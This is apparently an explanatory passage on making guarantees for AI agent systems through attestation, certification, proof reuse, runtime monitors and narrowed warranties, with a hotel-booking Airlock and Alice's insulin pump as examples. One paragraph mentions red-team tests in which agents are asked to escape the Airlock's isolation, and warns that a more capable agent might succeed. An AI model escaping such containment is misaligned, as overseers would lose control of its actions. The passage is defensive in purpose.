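The best approach is to have software enforce as many assumptions as possible, so that nobody has to remember them. The Airlock won't start a contract unless the evidence for its assumptions passes a check, though software can't confirm every fact about a hotel or a payment company. Before signing, the parties can also use *remote attestation*, in which a machine provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running.

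Specialists can read the rest of the list for other people. Near and Darais want a future standard to prescribe a solution for every hazard in their guidelines, which would make it possible to certify systems. Most buyers could then rely on a certificate instead of reading the details, but it would cover only hazards known when the standard was written. Discrete noise, for example, removed the known rounding hazard but introduced a timing leak.

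A well-organised list is also easier to maintain. If a payment provider changes its access rules, developers can use the tree to find the contracts that depend on the old rules. They can also reuse a proof about a payment tool in many contracts, as long as the other tools do not cause changes that the proof's model excludes. Reuse spreads the effort of careful checking across contracts, but a mistake in a shared premise affects every contract that relies on it.

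### Premises that nobody can test in advance

No test before deployment can show that a hotel will honour next month's reservation, or that a pump's model will fit every future patient. Isolation is also hard to test, because the theorem covers every agent only if isolation holds for every agent. Testers can ask today's agents to escape from the Airlock, but if those agents fail, a more capable one might still succeed.

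A monitor with a backup controller can catch some of these failures after deployment, but only if they leave a trace in time to act on it. When the available records can't reveal a failure, Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must either get other evidence or explicitly accept the risk.

A supplier can also narrow the guarantee to conditions that it has tested or can monitor. The guarantee for Alice's pump might cover only patients like those in the clinical trial, and lapse when more than 2 of the last 12 glucose readings are missing. The pump would then have to warn her and switch to a backup that does not need those readings.
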